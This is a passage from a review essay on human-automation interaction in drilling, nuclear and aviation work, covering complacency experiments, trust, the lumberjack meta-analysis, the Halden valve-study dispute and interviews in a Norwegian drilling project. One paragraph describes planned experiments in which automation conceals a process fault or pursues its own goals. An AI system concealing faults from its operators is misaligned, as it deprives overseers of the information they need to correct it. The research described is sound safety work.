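The claim about limited intelligence is the most outdated of the five. Endsley drew on the ChatGPT of early 2023, and models have since become far more capable, including at problems that are new to them. The other four claims describe effects that grow as systems improve, so they answer the objection. To support the claim about compensating, she cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own situation awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures. In a study of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, and 45% reported more complacency.

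Endsley states that the reply holds as long as people have to correct the system's deficiencies. If a system never needed correcting, people's inability to correct it would not matter. The ironies also apply more fully to some rigs than to others. Engineers can inspect the logic of software built on fixed rules and physical models, so the difficulties specific to learning systems apply to it only in part. The conundrum still applies to it in full, because a driller can lose track of a well with either kind of software.

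Endsley proposes, among other remedies, a system that detects when it cannot handle a situation and signals for help early enough for the person to regain an understanding of what is happening. This would ease the timing problem central to Bainbridge's argument. It works only if the program can detect that it is outside the conditions it was built for, and designers may not have given it a way to detect situations they did not foresee.

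## Laboratory experiments on monitoring, trust and taking over

It is easiest to tell a loss of readiness from a selection effect in a laboratory. The experimenter programs the same failure into every participant's simulation, randomly assigns participants to different kinds of automation, and compares how they cope. Random assignment spreads skilled and careful people across the groups, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the automation. Early experiments, many from around 1980, compared automation with no automation. From the 1990s on, experimenters also varied how much of the work the machine did.

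### Failures that participants missed

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people on a computer flight simulation. Over four half-hour sessions, participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants had to notice themselves. The share it caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

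After about 20 minutes, people working with the constant routine detected far fewer of its failures than people working with the changing one. The experimenters called this complacency. Some of the constant routines performed poorly throughout, so the experiment compared steady automation with changing automation, not good with bad. Changing performance seems to give people a reason to keep checking a routine.

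When monitoring was their only task, participants in this simulation detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. They monitored poorly when they also had two other tasks. The first result qualifies Bainbridge's claim that nobody can watch a quiet display for more than half an hour. A driller who follows an automatic sequence on several screens while watching the drill floor also has to divide attention between tasks.

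"Complacency" suggests a fault of character, which the result does not establish. Someone doing three tasks, one of which is automated, has good reason to look at the automated one less. Counting missed failures is not enough to show that participants looked too seldom. An experimenter would also need to work out how often they should have looked, given the consequences of missing a malfunction and how much checking harmed their performance on the other tasks.

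Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency in 2010. They concluded that it arises when several tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not remove it. They treated it together with automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's advice replace one's own search for information. This leads to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the automation gave no warning, as when a driller overlooks a rising mud tank level because the kick alarm is silent. It also leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice without noticing that it is wrong.

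### Taking over after different amounts of automation

An operator who notices a failure must then take over the work. Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that gives advice by applying stored rules. Participants had different degrees of control over the decisions. When the expert system failed, those with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. Awareness was lower at higher levels of automation, and the experimenters thought the most likely cause was that participants had shifted from actively working out decisions to passively following them.

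Such an experiment is too short for people to forget how to navigate, so the slower decisions cannot come from the fading of skill over months that Bainbridge feared. They support the explanation that Kaber and Endsley later gave, that a supervisor loses track of the process because there is less reason to think about it. However, the experimenters controlled the level of automation but not awareness itself, so something else about the highly automated conditions could have caused both the low awareness and the slow decisions.

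Letting the computer carry out the actions helped participants in Kaber and Endsley's 30-person simulation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), very probably a fuller account of the same simulation, reports that people recovered less well after a failure if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves.

The damage came from automating decisions in the 1995 experiment and from automating execution in the 1999 one. A rig on which the driller makes every decision but software moves all the pipe would look safe by the 1995 result and less safe by the 1999 result. Both results can be true, because the 1995 task, navigation, is mostly deciding, while the 1999 task also involved keeping up with events. Designers have to choose which part of the work to leave to people, so "keep people in the loop" is too vague as advice.

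### How trust falls and recovers

In work published in 1996, Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray studied trust using a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Participants could leave the pumps on automatic or control them by hand, and they answered questions about their trust after each session. Their trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust significantly, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. This could easily lead to disuse, for example if a driller sees a harmless error on one screen and switches off a function that works.

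Muir had expected trust in an unfamiliar machine to develop as it does between people, resting first on predictability (the machine acts consistently), then on dependability (one can rely on the machine as a whole) and finally on faith (it will cope with situations nobody has seen yet). Muir and Moray found the reverse order, with faith first. Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the pasteuriser and repeated the experiment with 12 male students, then again with engineering students. Neither order appeared, and dependability was generally the best predictor of trust throughout.

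This disagreement is not surprising with so few people. In a group of 12, a measured correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about 0.04 and 0.87, so the order of three predictors can change by chance. Participants in the repetition also used automatic control more than manual, unlike those in the original, and may have started with more experience of automated machines. The order in which trust develops is therefore a poor basis for designing a training course.

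The finding that trust falls after a fault and then recovers has held up better. In a 1992 process-control experiment by Moray and John Lee (the Lee of Lee and See), trust was lowest when a fault first appeared. It then partly recovered, even though the fault continued. In the 2020 thesis, Lee also found that trust grows with use and that people regain it after a fault if the machine then runs without error. In the new pasteuriser experiments, faults affected trust less than the original work would suggest. In several driving experiments that the thesis reviews, trust recovered completely. In one of them, a request to take over the car lowered trust only immediately afterwards, and trust went on rising over the whole drive.

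Recovery of trust is appropriate if someone has repaired the fault. If the fault remains and appears only in certain conditions, trust should stay low for those conditions. Most of these experiments collected a single rating of overall trust, which cannot show whether trust stayed low for the conditions in which the fault appears.

Another driving experiment in the thesis connects ratings to behaviour. The experimenters gave some drivers introductory information meant to raise their trust in the automation, and those drivers relied on the automation more and paid less attention than the others. Because the experimenters changed only the information, this is better evidence that trust affects monitoring than a correlation between the two would be.

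### What 18 experiments show together

Single experiments of this size often disagree. Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues therefore combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis to test Wickens's "lumberjack" idea that more automation helps in normal operation but does more harm when it fails. The experiments dated from 1990 onwards and compared at least two degrees of automation in fields such as aviation and process control.

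The experiments used very different machines, so the researchers needed a common way to compare how automated they were. They divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. On a rig, a program might pick out the readings that matter, work out that the well is taking in fluid, recommend a response and close the valve. A system counted as more automated if it did more within a stage, reached a later stage, or both. This method does not measure how much more automated one system is than another. It also cannot rank a system that does a lot at an early stage against one that does a little at a late stage, but none of the 18 experiments made that comparison.

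For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by the result, for example by how well people performed after a failure. Conditions that did not differ significantly shared a rank. They then measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau:

τ = (*A* − *D*) / √(*P* × *Q*)

*A* is the number of pairs of conditions in which the more automated condition has the higher result, and *D* is the number in which it has the lower result. *P* is the number of pairs that differ in automation, and *Q* is the number that differ in result. For example, if three systems differ in automation and the most automated performs significantly better than the other two, which perform about equally, then *A* = 2, *D* = 0, *P* = 3 and *Q* = 2, so τ = 2/√6 = 0.82. A value of 1 means that the result always rises with automation, and −1 means that it always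 falls.

| Result | Experiments | Rises with automation | No clear trend | Falls with automation | Average τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | −0.34 |
| Performance on a second task while it works | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 | +0.29 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | 2 | 4 | 6 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 | −0.29 |

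Both effects are in the direction the lumberjack idea predicts. The benefit in ordinary running is well established, since twelve of sixteen experiments found it and an average this high would arise by chance less than once in a thousand. The disadvantage after a failure is less certain. An average as low as −0.34 would arise by chance about 3 times in 100, or about 6 times in 100 if the test also allowed for the possibility that automation helps after a failure.

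The evidence on workload is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports a probability of 0.056 for that average, but the test statistic beside it (−1.284, from 12 experiments) corresponds to about 0.11. More automation may well reduce workload in many settings, but these experiments do not establish that as a general rule.

The best-known finding concerns the difference between systems that analyse information and systems that select an action. Six of the experiments compared the two. In these, the average was +0.68 for ordinary performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, a much sharper trade-off than in the whole set. The explanation is that people have to understand the situation to choose an action themselves, but not to receive a recommendation.

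This matters for drilling because many products go just beyond presenting information and select an action. In the advisory mode of the North Sea trial, for instance, the program selected each change and the driller then approved it. A designer who relied on the meta-analysis would have the software show that the annulus is narrowing and leave the driller to decide how to respond.

However, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, so the figure of −0.90 is an average of just two coefficients, −0.82 and −1. Both experiments came from the same Berlin group, and two of its members also worked on the meta-analysis. Without them, the average for performance after failure shrinks from −0.34 across all nine experiments to −0.17 across the other seven, which could easily be chance. The boundary may still be right, since there is good reason to expect it and the 1995 navigation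 experiment fits it. But it is a promising hypothesis based on a small number of experiments, and a company should not treat it as a settled rule.

Tau also describes only the order of the results, not their size. An experiment with two conditions can give only −1, 0 or 1, so a small but significant difference counts as much as a disastrous one. A small experiment that misses a real effect counts as zero, which pulls the average towards zero. For both reasons, these coefficients cannot give the proportion of failures that people mishandle, which the break-even calculation for the invented plant requires.

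Onnasch and colleagues also rejected the popular advice, based partly on the 1995 experiment, that a medium degree of automation is best. They saw no degree below which the benefits come without drawbacks. They examined whether conditions such as clearer displays, fewer simultaneous tasks and more experienced participants softened the trade-off. They found no such effect, but warned that 18 experiments were too few to rule one out. Their result on displays therefore does not contradict the larger meta-analyses Endsley cites, in which automation that showed more of its workings caused fewer problems.

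### Why the first failure matters most

Participants who have seen the automation fail even once differ from those who have not, because they know that it can fail and probably know what a failure looks like. Before the first failure, participants have only seen evidence that the machine works.

Laplace's rule of succession shows how much a single failure should change a reasonable person's mind. If a machine has failed *k* times in *n* uses, and nothing else is known about it, the rule estimates the chance of failure at the next use as

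(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

After 98 uses without a failure, the estimated chance of failure is 1 in 100. If the next use fails, the estimate nearly doubles, to 2 in 101, and a first failure has this effect however long the good record was. A second failure raises the estimate by about half, and a tenth by about a tenth. A sharp drop in trust at the first fault is therefore more rational than it may look, although people do not calculate in this way and their trust may fall further than the rule suggests.

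The first failure a participant meets in an experiment is the one that resembles real operations. A driller may work for a year or more before a particular function fails, and will then have had no recent practice in handling the failure. Experimenters want to study this first encounter, but they can observe it only once per participant.

Each person can experience a first failure only once, so measuring how people respond to it takes many participants. Suppose that 20% of people miss the first failure with one system and 40% with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level, an experimenter needs about 80 people in each group. With 20 in each group, the miss rate with the second system would have to be about 62% to give the same chance. Most experimenters have far fewer people than they need, so they expose each person to many failures and average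 the results. The average can hide the response to the first failure. If people miss the first failure 60% of the time and later ones 10% of the time, an experiment with 20 failures per person gives an average miss rate of 12.5%.

Another difficulty is that people who volunteer for a study of automation suspect that something will go wrong, and it usually does within an hour or two. Even the first failure therefore surprises them less than it would surprise an operator on a night shift.

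One practical use of the idea is to let people experience failures in training before they meet one at work. Earlier research had found that this affects how people perform with automation. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included such training, so its results describe people who had no such preparation.

### Cars and AI advice

Much of the later research uses partly automated cars, in which the driver has to supervise the system and take over when it fails. Not all of the results match the older ones. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, set out to combine experiments on such cars because earlier findings were mixed. Some researchers had found that automation pushed drivers' workload away from a suitable level, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some had also found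 that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the system on. The disagreement about workload is consistent with the weak workload result in the 2014 meta-analysis.

The older experiments can be used to predict how people will respond to advice from artificial intelligence. A program that recommends an action goes beyond analysis to selection, whether it uses fixed rules or a trained model, so people who follow its advice should be less ready when it is wrong. If its accuracy is steady and they have other work to do, they should also miss more of its errors. The experiments do not establish how large these effects are with present-day models, because the expert systems and monitoring routines of the 1990s were much simpler and gave less fluent explanations.

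Testing these predictions gets harder as the models improve. If a model gives wrong advice once in 1,000 cases and each participant sees 100 cases, about nine participants in ten will see no error at all. An experimenter relying on natural errors would need about 840 people in each group for 80 of them to see an error. Experimenters can plant errors instead, but a planted error may be easier to spot than the plausible mistakes a good model makes. Repeating the old design properly would require a long run of correct advice, one realistic error, and a comparison group that made the same decisions without help.

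### From the laboratory to the control room

Random assignment lets these experiments show cause and effect, which interviews and accident reports cannot do. They show that the way work is divided between people and automation can by itself make people slower or less observant when the automation fails, even if they are as able as anyone else. The experiments do not establish how large the effect would be on a rig, because some differences between laboratory and rig conditions would increase it and others would reduce it.

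Of the 18 pooled experiments, 14 used students, one used Air Force personnel who were new to the task, and three used experts. A student who has practised briefly has little skill to lose, so the experiments leave out the slow decline in skill that worried Bainbridge and probably understate the harm of automation for a career driller. But a student also has no experience to draw on, and a driller with twenty years at the controls may recover from a failure that a beginner could not handle. The trade-off looked much the same for experts and students, but three experiments are too few to settle this, and Jamieson and Skraaning dispute whether the pattern holds for complex professional work.

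Frequent failures keep participants alert, which again makes monitoring easier in the laboratory than on the rig. But a driller has a much stronger reason to keep checking, because a driller who misses a kick may lose the well or be killed, while a participant who misses a malfunction loses a few points.

Participants also work alone. A driller has colleagues on the drill floor and often specialists onshore who follow the same data. Any of them may notice what the driller has missed, or each may assume that somebody else is watching. An experiment with one person and one screen cannot show which happens more often.

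## Simulator studies of realistic work

A full-scope simulator copies a whole control room and calculates how the plant would respond. Professional crews can work in it for hours with their usual procedures and colleagues, while the experimenters decide what fails and when. Such studies avoid the weaknesses of laboratory experiments that use student participants and simple tasks, but they are expensive, so few crews take part.

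### A stuck valve in a nuclear control room

The best-known test of the lumberjack idea on professionals comes from nuclear power. Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology (IFE) reanalysed an experiment that IFE had run in its Halden simulator in 2002. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they concluded that the expected harm did not appear.

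Eight licensed crews took part. Nuclear operators follow written procedures step by step, and the automation was a computer system that helped them do so. Each crew worked through four versions of a scenario, one without automation and three with different degrees of it.

Skraaning and Jamieson describe the scenario in a later reply to their critics. The crew began with a periodic test of the pressure relief system, which took about half an hour. They opened and closed 16 pilot valves, which operate the larger relief valves, and checked that each relief valve had closed. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open. The automation could not continue because the plant was not in the condition the next step required. The correct response was to close a block valve coupled to the stuck relief valve.

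The experimenters then added a disturbance, such as a leak in the turbine hall or the loss of a condenser cooling pump, which opened the relief valves. With one valve stuck open, the plant would lose coolant and cool rapidly unless somebody closed the block valve. Finally the reactor shut down automatically, which opened the relief valves again and exposed the same fault.

| Measure | Change as automation increased |
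|---|---|
| Response time | None detected |
| Task performance, scored by experts | None detected |
| Workload | None detected |
| Situation awareness, from a questionnaire after the scenario | Improved |
| Operators' ratings of how well they and the automation worked together | Worsened |
| Operators' ratings of out-of-the-loop problems | Worsened |

The improvement in situation awareness contradicts the lumberjack idea, but it is statistically fragile. Skraaning and Jamieson attribute 30% of the variation in the scores to a straight-line rise with automation (*p* = 0.01). The broader test, of whether the four conditions differed at all, was borderline. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, report it as *F*(3, 63) = 2.68, *p* = 0.05, which corresponds to a much smaller share of the variation:

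(3 × 2.68) / (3 × 2.68 + 63) = 0.11

The analysis also seems to have treated 22 operators as separate cases, since its 63 error degrees of freedom equal (22 − 1) × (4 − 1). Operators in the same crew share one run of the scenario, so their scores are probably alike. If so, the evidence is weaker than the *p*-values suggest.

The same presentation covers three other studies. In one, which used a simulator belonging to the French electricity company EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no detectable effect on workload, situation awareness or performance after a failure. If each person worked under all three conditions, the reported statistics correspond to only six participants. The slides describe them in one place as mostly engineers and in another as licensed operators. The participants worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system, so this experiment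 is weak evidence about professional crews.

In a Halden study from 2009, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched performance data, video and interviews for moments when operators had lost track of the process. They judged that operators had probably lost track in 17 cases and were in the loop in 127. After experts had examined the 17 cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. The study had no comparison group with less automation, so it cannot show whether the operators would have performed better if they had done more of the work themselves.

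In the oldest study, from 1998, experts had classified six scenarios as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check this by counting automatic controllers, protective functions and manual interventions, but almost any classification was possible depending on the formula they chose. They suspect that the level of automation cannot be separated from the task in real work. This is too strong as a general claim, because the procedure experiments varied the automation while keeping the type of task the same. Still, the problem they found is a good reason to distrust a single automation score for a whole rig.

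### Whether the experiment was a fair test

Christopher Wickens, who proposed the lumberjack idea, and three colleagues answered in the same journal. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, praised the realism of the valve experiment but raised five objections to it. ("DOA" is the degree of automation.)

The experimenters did not measure how well crews performed while everything was working, so they could not test whether automation improves routine work but worsens recovery. They could still test recovery by itself, and recovery matters most for safety.

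The objection to the awareness measure is also strong. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Similarly, a driller may know that the return flow matters and still miss that it has risen.

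Skraaning and Jamieson reply that no awareness measure is well validated for process control, and that pausing a simulation to ask questions disturbs the work. They developed the questionnaire as a cheaper substitute for an eye-tracking method. In two studies, scores from that method had correlated at about −0.5 with scores on an earlier awareness test. The rejoinder does not explain the minus sign, which would count against the eye-tracking method unless higher scores mean better awareness on one measure and worse awareness on the other. Either way, the correlation is not direct evidence about the questionnaire. The questionnaire result therefore does not establish that awareness improved, but it also gives no sign that awareness fell.

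Sample size is harder to judge. Suppose the effect of automation on response time varies between crews with a standard deviation of 60 seconds. With eight crews, a comparison of two conditions would have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of about 70 seconds. A smaller delay could still be serious in a control room.

Jamieson and Skraaning therefore added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. In this new analysis, which is their best answer to the critics, they again found no effect of automation on response time (*p* = 0.78) or task performance (*p* = 0.70). They report a power of 0.94, meaning a 94% chance of detecting a real effect, but that figure applies only to an effect of a particular size, which they do not state in the rejoinder.

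Another problem is that every version of the scenario involved a stuck relief valve, so crews had good reason to expect one after their first run. The periodic test was even meant to let them see the failure before the disturbance began. More data of the same kind cannot solve this problem. Only eight runs were a crew's first, about two for each degree of automation, and these most resemble a surprise at work.

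Skraaning and Jamieson answer that repetition did not make the task easy. Some crews never found the block-valve solution, and others found it late or failed to use it again in the next version. The crews also had to handle several problems at once, as they would in a real plant. The scenarios were therefore demanding, but such large differences between crews also make an effect of automation harder to detect.

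The operators' own ratings supported the lumberjack idea more clearly than any other measure. As the procedures became more automated, operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems and poorer cooperation with the system. Wickens and colleagues think these ratings deserved more weight. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that the operators may have been unfamiliar with the automation or disliked it. People judge their own situation awareness poorly, as the studies Endsley collected show, so the ratings do not prove that readiness fell. A company should still follow up such ratings, because operators who find a system hard to work with may stop using it.

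In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion. They are right that the laboratory pattern has not been shown to hold for complex professional work, and that designers should not treat it as a law. But their stronger claim, that the model "has little to offer designers", does not follow from an experiment that could easily have missed a moderate effect. In the invented plant described earlier, the benefit of automation disappeared when operators mishandled 9.4% of unexpected disturbances rather than 5%, and an experiment with eight crews cannot detect a difference of that size.

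### What counts as an automation failure

Wickens and colleagues' remaining objection is that the valve failed but the automation did not. To test the lumberjack idea properly, the procedure system would have had to stop working, suggest a wrong step or fail to report a critical condition. If the system keeps working when plant equipment fails, more automation may simply give the crew more help.

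Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, reply that this definition is too narrow. They also reject the opposite extreme, which would count anything unexpected that the automation does. Their classification, which Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, presents in full, distinguishes three main types:

- **Elementary failures** are faults in the automation itself, such as a programming error or a loss of power.
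- **Systemic failures** arise from the automation's connection to the rest of the plant. It may receive false sensor data, conceal a broken component, work against another automatic system or operate outside the conditions it was designed for.
- **Human-automation interaction breakdowns** come from a design that people cannot work with, for example because it hides its modes or blocks an action they need to take.

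The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show why the systemic type matters. The flight-control software worked as its designers had specified, but it acted on false sensor readings and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. From the pilots' point of view, this was clearly an automation failure. On a rig, a pressure controller with perfect software could cause similar trouble if its flow meter gave a wrong reading.

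Skraaning and Jamieson are therefore right to want a broader definition. In the valve experiment, however, the automation stopped because it could not continue, and the crew had already seen the stuck valve during the periodic test. A system that keeps running on false data is more dangerous, because the operator first has to realise that anything is wrong. The experiment provides little evidence of how crews would cope with that.

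In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues compared levels of automation in a simulation of railway signalling, with both normal and disrupted phases. Participants reported less workload as automation increased, even during disruption, and their performance varied least at the highest level. This is good evidence that automation can help people handle disrupted traffic, but this study, too, did not test how they cope when the automation itself sends a train the wrong way.

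Researchers have seldom tested systemic failures. Skraaning and Jamieson cite a review by Kanaan and Donmez, who applied the classification to 93 failure events in research on automated driving and found only two studies of systemic failures. In most of the experiments, the automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode. Such experiments may prepare designers poorly for accidents like the 737 MAX crashes.

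IFE has since begun experiments on systemic failures in a smaller simulator of a modular nuclear reactor. According to Skraaning, the scenarios include automation that hides a process fault, pursues its own goals without detecting the fault, or works against another automatic system. IFE (2024) lists the second of these experiments in the programme for a May 2025 research meeting. Operators take part individually, which makes it easier to recruit enough of them but leaves them without a colleague who might notice what they miss.

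### Mode confusion in simulated drilling

Mode confusion, which means acting on a wrong belief about which mode a system is in or what it is doing in that mode, also occurs in drilling. Iversen and colleagues (2013), in *Drilling Automation*, give the example of a Swedish JAS Gripen fighter that crashed on a test flight in the 1980s. The pilot tried to correct an instability by hand while the aircraft's computer was also correcting it.

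In their drilling example, a controller limits the flow from the pumps to keep the pressure at the bottom of the well below the fracture pressure. The crew switches to a heavier mud, but nobody enters its properties in the controller. The driller relies on the controller to keep the flow low enough, and the rock fractures.

Some invented figures show how large the error can be. In a vertical well 3,000 metres deep, mud of 1.50 kg/l gives 441 bar at rest. If the rock fractures at 480 bar, pumping friction can safely add 39 bar. Mud of 1.60 kg/l gives 471 bar at rest, which leaves room for only 9 bar of friction. A controller still set for the 1.50 kg/l mud would allow 39 bar of friction, so the pressure could reach 510 bar while the controller calculated 480.

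If friction rises in proportion to the flow, the driller can safely pump at only 23% (9/39) of the rate that the controller allows. If friction rises with the square of the flow, the safe rate is 48% (√(9/39)) of the allowed rate.

The danger also builds gradually. The heavier mud first travels down inside the pipe and raises the pressure at the bottom only as it climbs the annulus. When it has filled the lower half, the pressure at rest is 456 bar. With a steady 20 bar of friction, the rock would fracture when the new mud had filled about 63% of the annulus. The driller would not have touched the controls just before the fracture, so would have no recent action to suspect. A pressure sensor near the bit could reveal the growing error if a person or program compared its readings with the controller's calculation.

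Iversen and colleagues developed a systematic way to search for such traps using model checking, an established computer science technique. An analyst describes a system as a set of possible states and the events that lead from one to another. A program then searches the sequences of events that the description allows for any that reach a forbidden state. To look for mode confusion, the analyst can also describe what the driller believes and forbid any state in which a wrong belief would be dangerous.

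This can cover far more cases than a simulator exercise. If six drilling tasks each have the four settings in NOV's scheme, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, more than any crew could rehearse, even before counting the orders in which a driller might change the settings. But the program can find only the traps that follow from its description of the system and the driller. If nobody thought to include mud density, the search would miss the example above.

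The research institute IRIS in Stavanger built a virtual test environment for the study, and the researchers simulated their test cases in it. The abstract discusses how the level of automation "may influence" a driller's performance but does not mention any drillers as participants. The study is therefore best cited as evidence that a plausible sequence of events can lead to a dangerous misunderstanding, not as a measurement showing that drillers make more errors as automation increases. Such evidence is useful to a designer even without an error rate.

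A master's thesis, *The Influence of Automation on Human Error in Managed Pressure Drilling* (2014), examined the switch from automatic to manual control in a Halliburton system. Software controlled the valve and the back-pressure pump during normal drilling, but people took over both by hand if the well began to lose mud into the rock. Tasks also moved frequently between the driller and a separate pressure-control operator, and a mistake by either could leave the well short of mud and cause a kick. The analysis was done on paper and gives no probability for such a mistake, but it describes the kind of takeover that worried Bainbridge.

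### Detecting kicks under stress

Automation can also help in rare situations, provided its designers have foreseen them. A driller may go years without a serious kick, but engineers know what one looks like and what the crew should do. JPT's *Automation Reduces Human Error in Influx Detection and Well Control* describes stress tests of drillers and a system designed to assist them. The system helps the driller detect the kick, "space out" (move the pipe so that the blowout preventer does not close on a thick joint in the pipe) and prepare to close the well.

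Fluid keeps entering the well until the crew closes it, so a faster response means a smaller kick, which is generally easier to remove safely. If fluid enters at 200 litres a minute, closing the well in two minutes instead of five reduces the influx from 1,000 litres to 400. The system also adjusts its monitoring to the state of the well to reduce false alarms, which should make drillers less likely to ignore a real one.

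The stress tests are evidence in favour of automating this work, although the project set out to prove that automation helps. The most convincing comparison would test the same drillers on similar kicks with and without the system. Even then, drillers in a test know that a kick is likely, so they probably detect it sooner than they would on an ordinary shift. This would understate the benefit of automatic detection. But a test in which the system always works cannot show what happens when it misses a kick and the driller has learned to wait for its alarm.

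### The skills that pilots keep

Long-term loss of skill is difficult to study in a simulator because it develops over years. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) reports a study that approached the problem by testing sixteen working airline pilots. They flew routine and non-routine scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers varied how much automation the pilots used, graded their flying and asked what they were thinking about.

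The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

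This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected the fine skill of manual control to fade. It fits better with Kaber and Endsley's emphasis on the loss of mental engagement. However, the researchers did not test the pilots before their years of using automation, so some of the weaknesses may have been there from the start. The link with wandering thoughts is a correlation, and pilots who found the tasks difficult for other reasons may also have been less attentive.

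Unlike airline pilots, who learn to fly by hand before they use much automation, new drillers might start on an automated rig and never acquire the manual skill. The result suggests that an hour of practice on the joysticks would be too little for experienced drillers. Trainers could also remove the model's advice and some of the displays, and ask the driller to work out what the pressure at the bottom of the well should be and which sensor is wrong.

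## Interviews and observation inside automated drilling projects

Simulator studies start with a finished system, whereas interviews and observation can examine earlier stages, including what the designers and crew believed about each other and how the companies planned the training. Two research groups have used these methods to study offshore drilling in Norway. The safety researcher Gunhild Sætren and her colleagues followed one project for four years, and a group from SINTEF and the university NTNU later interviewed people from two newer projects.

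### A crew that did not ask questions

Sætren's study began in 2008, and she and her colleagues collected data until 2012. They conducted 43 interviews, ran two surveys and observed the work offshore and onshore, before, during and after the introduction of a new automated drilling system on one installation. To protect the people they interviewed, they do not describe the system in detail. The system automated equipment that crews had run by hand, and was meant to reach areas that nobody had been able to drill.

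In *A Study of a Technological Development Process* (Sætren, Hogenboom and Laumann, 2016), crew members said before the system came into use that they had the training and information they needed. They reasoned that the developers understood how competent they were and what their everyday work was like. They also generally trusted their managers and were happy to take part in the project. The paper describes how this trust contributed to a "non-questioning culture", in which crew members questioned neither the system nor the way the company was introducing it.

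The crew's trust differed from that in the laboratory experiments, where participants watched a machine perform and adjusted their opinion of it. The crew had no record of the system's performance. They trusted the people behind it and assumed that those people had done the necessary checks. Sætren (2014), in *Effects of insufficient human factors focus in a design phase*, concluded that researchers should use the word "trust" with more nuance. A driller who rightly trusts that managers mean well may still be wrong to assume that somebody has analysed the driller's tasks.

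Sætren's doctoral thesis, *Safety during changes* (2016), judges the crew's behaviour by two standards and gets opposite results. By one theory of change management, the project succeeded because the crew accepted the technology. By the theory of high reliability organisations, which recommends that people in hazardous work keep looking for failures and distrust simple explanations, the crew trusted too much. That theory also recommends deferring to experts, and the crew could reasonably have thought they were doing so, but they were themselves the experts on how a drilling crew would use the system.

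Sætren and Laumann take the criticism of change management further in *Organizational change management theories and safety* (2017). Many of the theories treat trust and willingness as the keys to success and resistance as something managers must overcome. They recommend methods such as persuasive communication to make people willing. But safety requires "trained scepticism" from the same people. A manager who has learned only these theories may mistake a useful question about a valve for resistance to change.

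The two standards conflict less than this suggests, since a driller can want a new system and still ask what happens when someone enters the wrong number. Acceptance also matters, because a system doesn't help if the crew refuses to use it. But acceptance alone doesn't show that the change is safe.

The evidence that the crew trusted the developers is fairly strong, because crew members expressed this trust before anything had gone wrong and hindsight cannot have influenced what they said. The evidence that trust led to harm is weaker. A serious incident followed, and Sætren and colleagues argue that the lack of questioning caused it "at least to some extent", but they had no more sceptical crew for comparison. To prevent the incident, a sceptical crew would also have needed to think of the right question and find someone who could answer it.

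### What the developers knew about the crew

The last seven of the 43 interviews were with developers and project members from three companies: the oil company that ordered the system, the main contractor that supplied it, and the main subcontractor, which designed the driller's screen. None of them worked for the drilling contractor that employed the crew. The interviews took place by telephone or video and lasted about an hour each. Sætren and colleagues also read the project documents.

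The technical work was thorough. The teams held HAZOP sessions, in which specialists examine a process for possible deviations and their consequences. They also carried out an FMECA, which lists the ways each part can fail and ranks them by seriousness, and ran qualification tests on the equipment. For people near the equipment, the teams considered only noise, lighting, walkways and the areas staff could no longer enter. Nobody analysed how people would operate the system. When the interviewer asked whether the HAZOP participants had human factors skills, the informant replied, "If they had what?"

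Task analysis and human error identification would both have been relevant. A task analysis sets out each step of an operation, who performs it and what that person has to know or decide. Human error identification then identifies what someone could do wrong at each step, what would follow and whether anyone could correct it in time. Norwegian rules and standards already called for task analysis, but according to Sætren and colleagues they did not explain in detail how or at what stage to do it. The regulator and standards bodies updated some of the rules only after the development phase.

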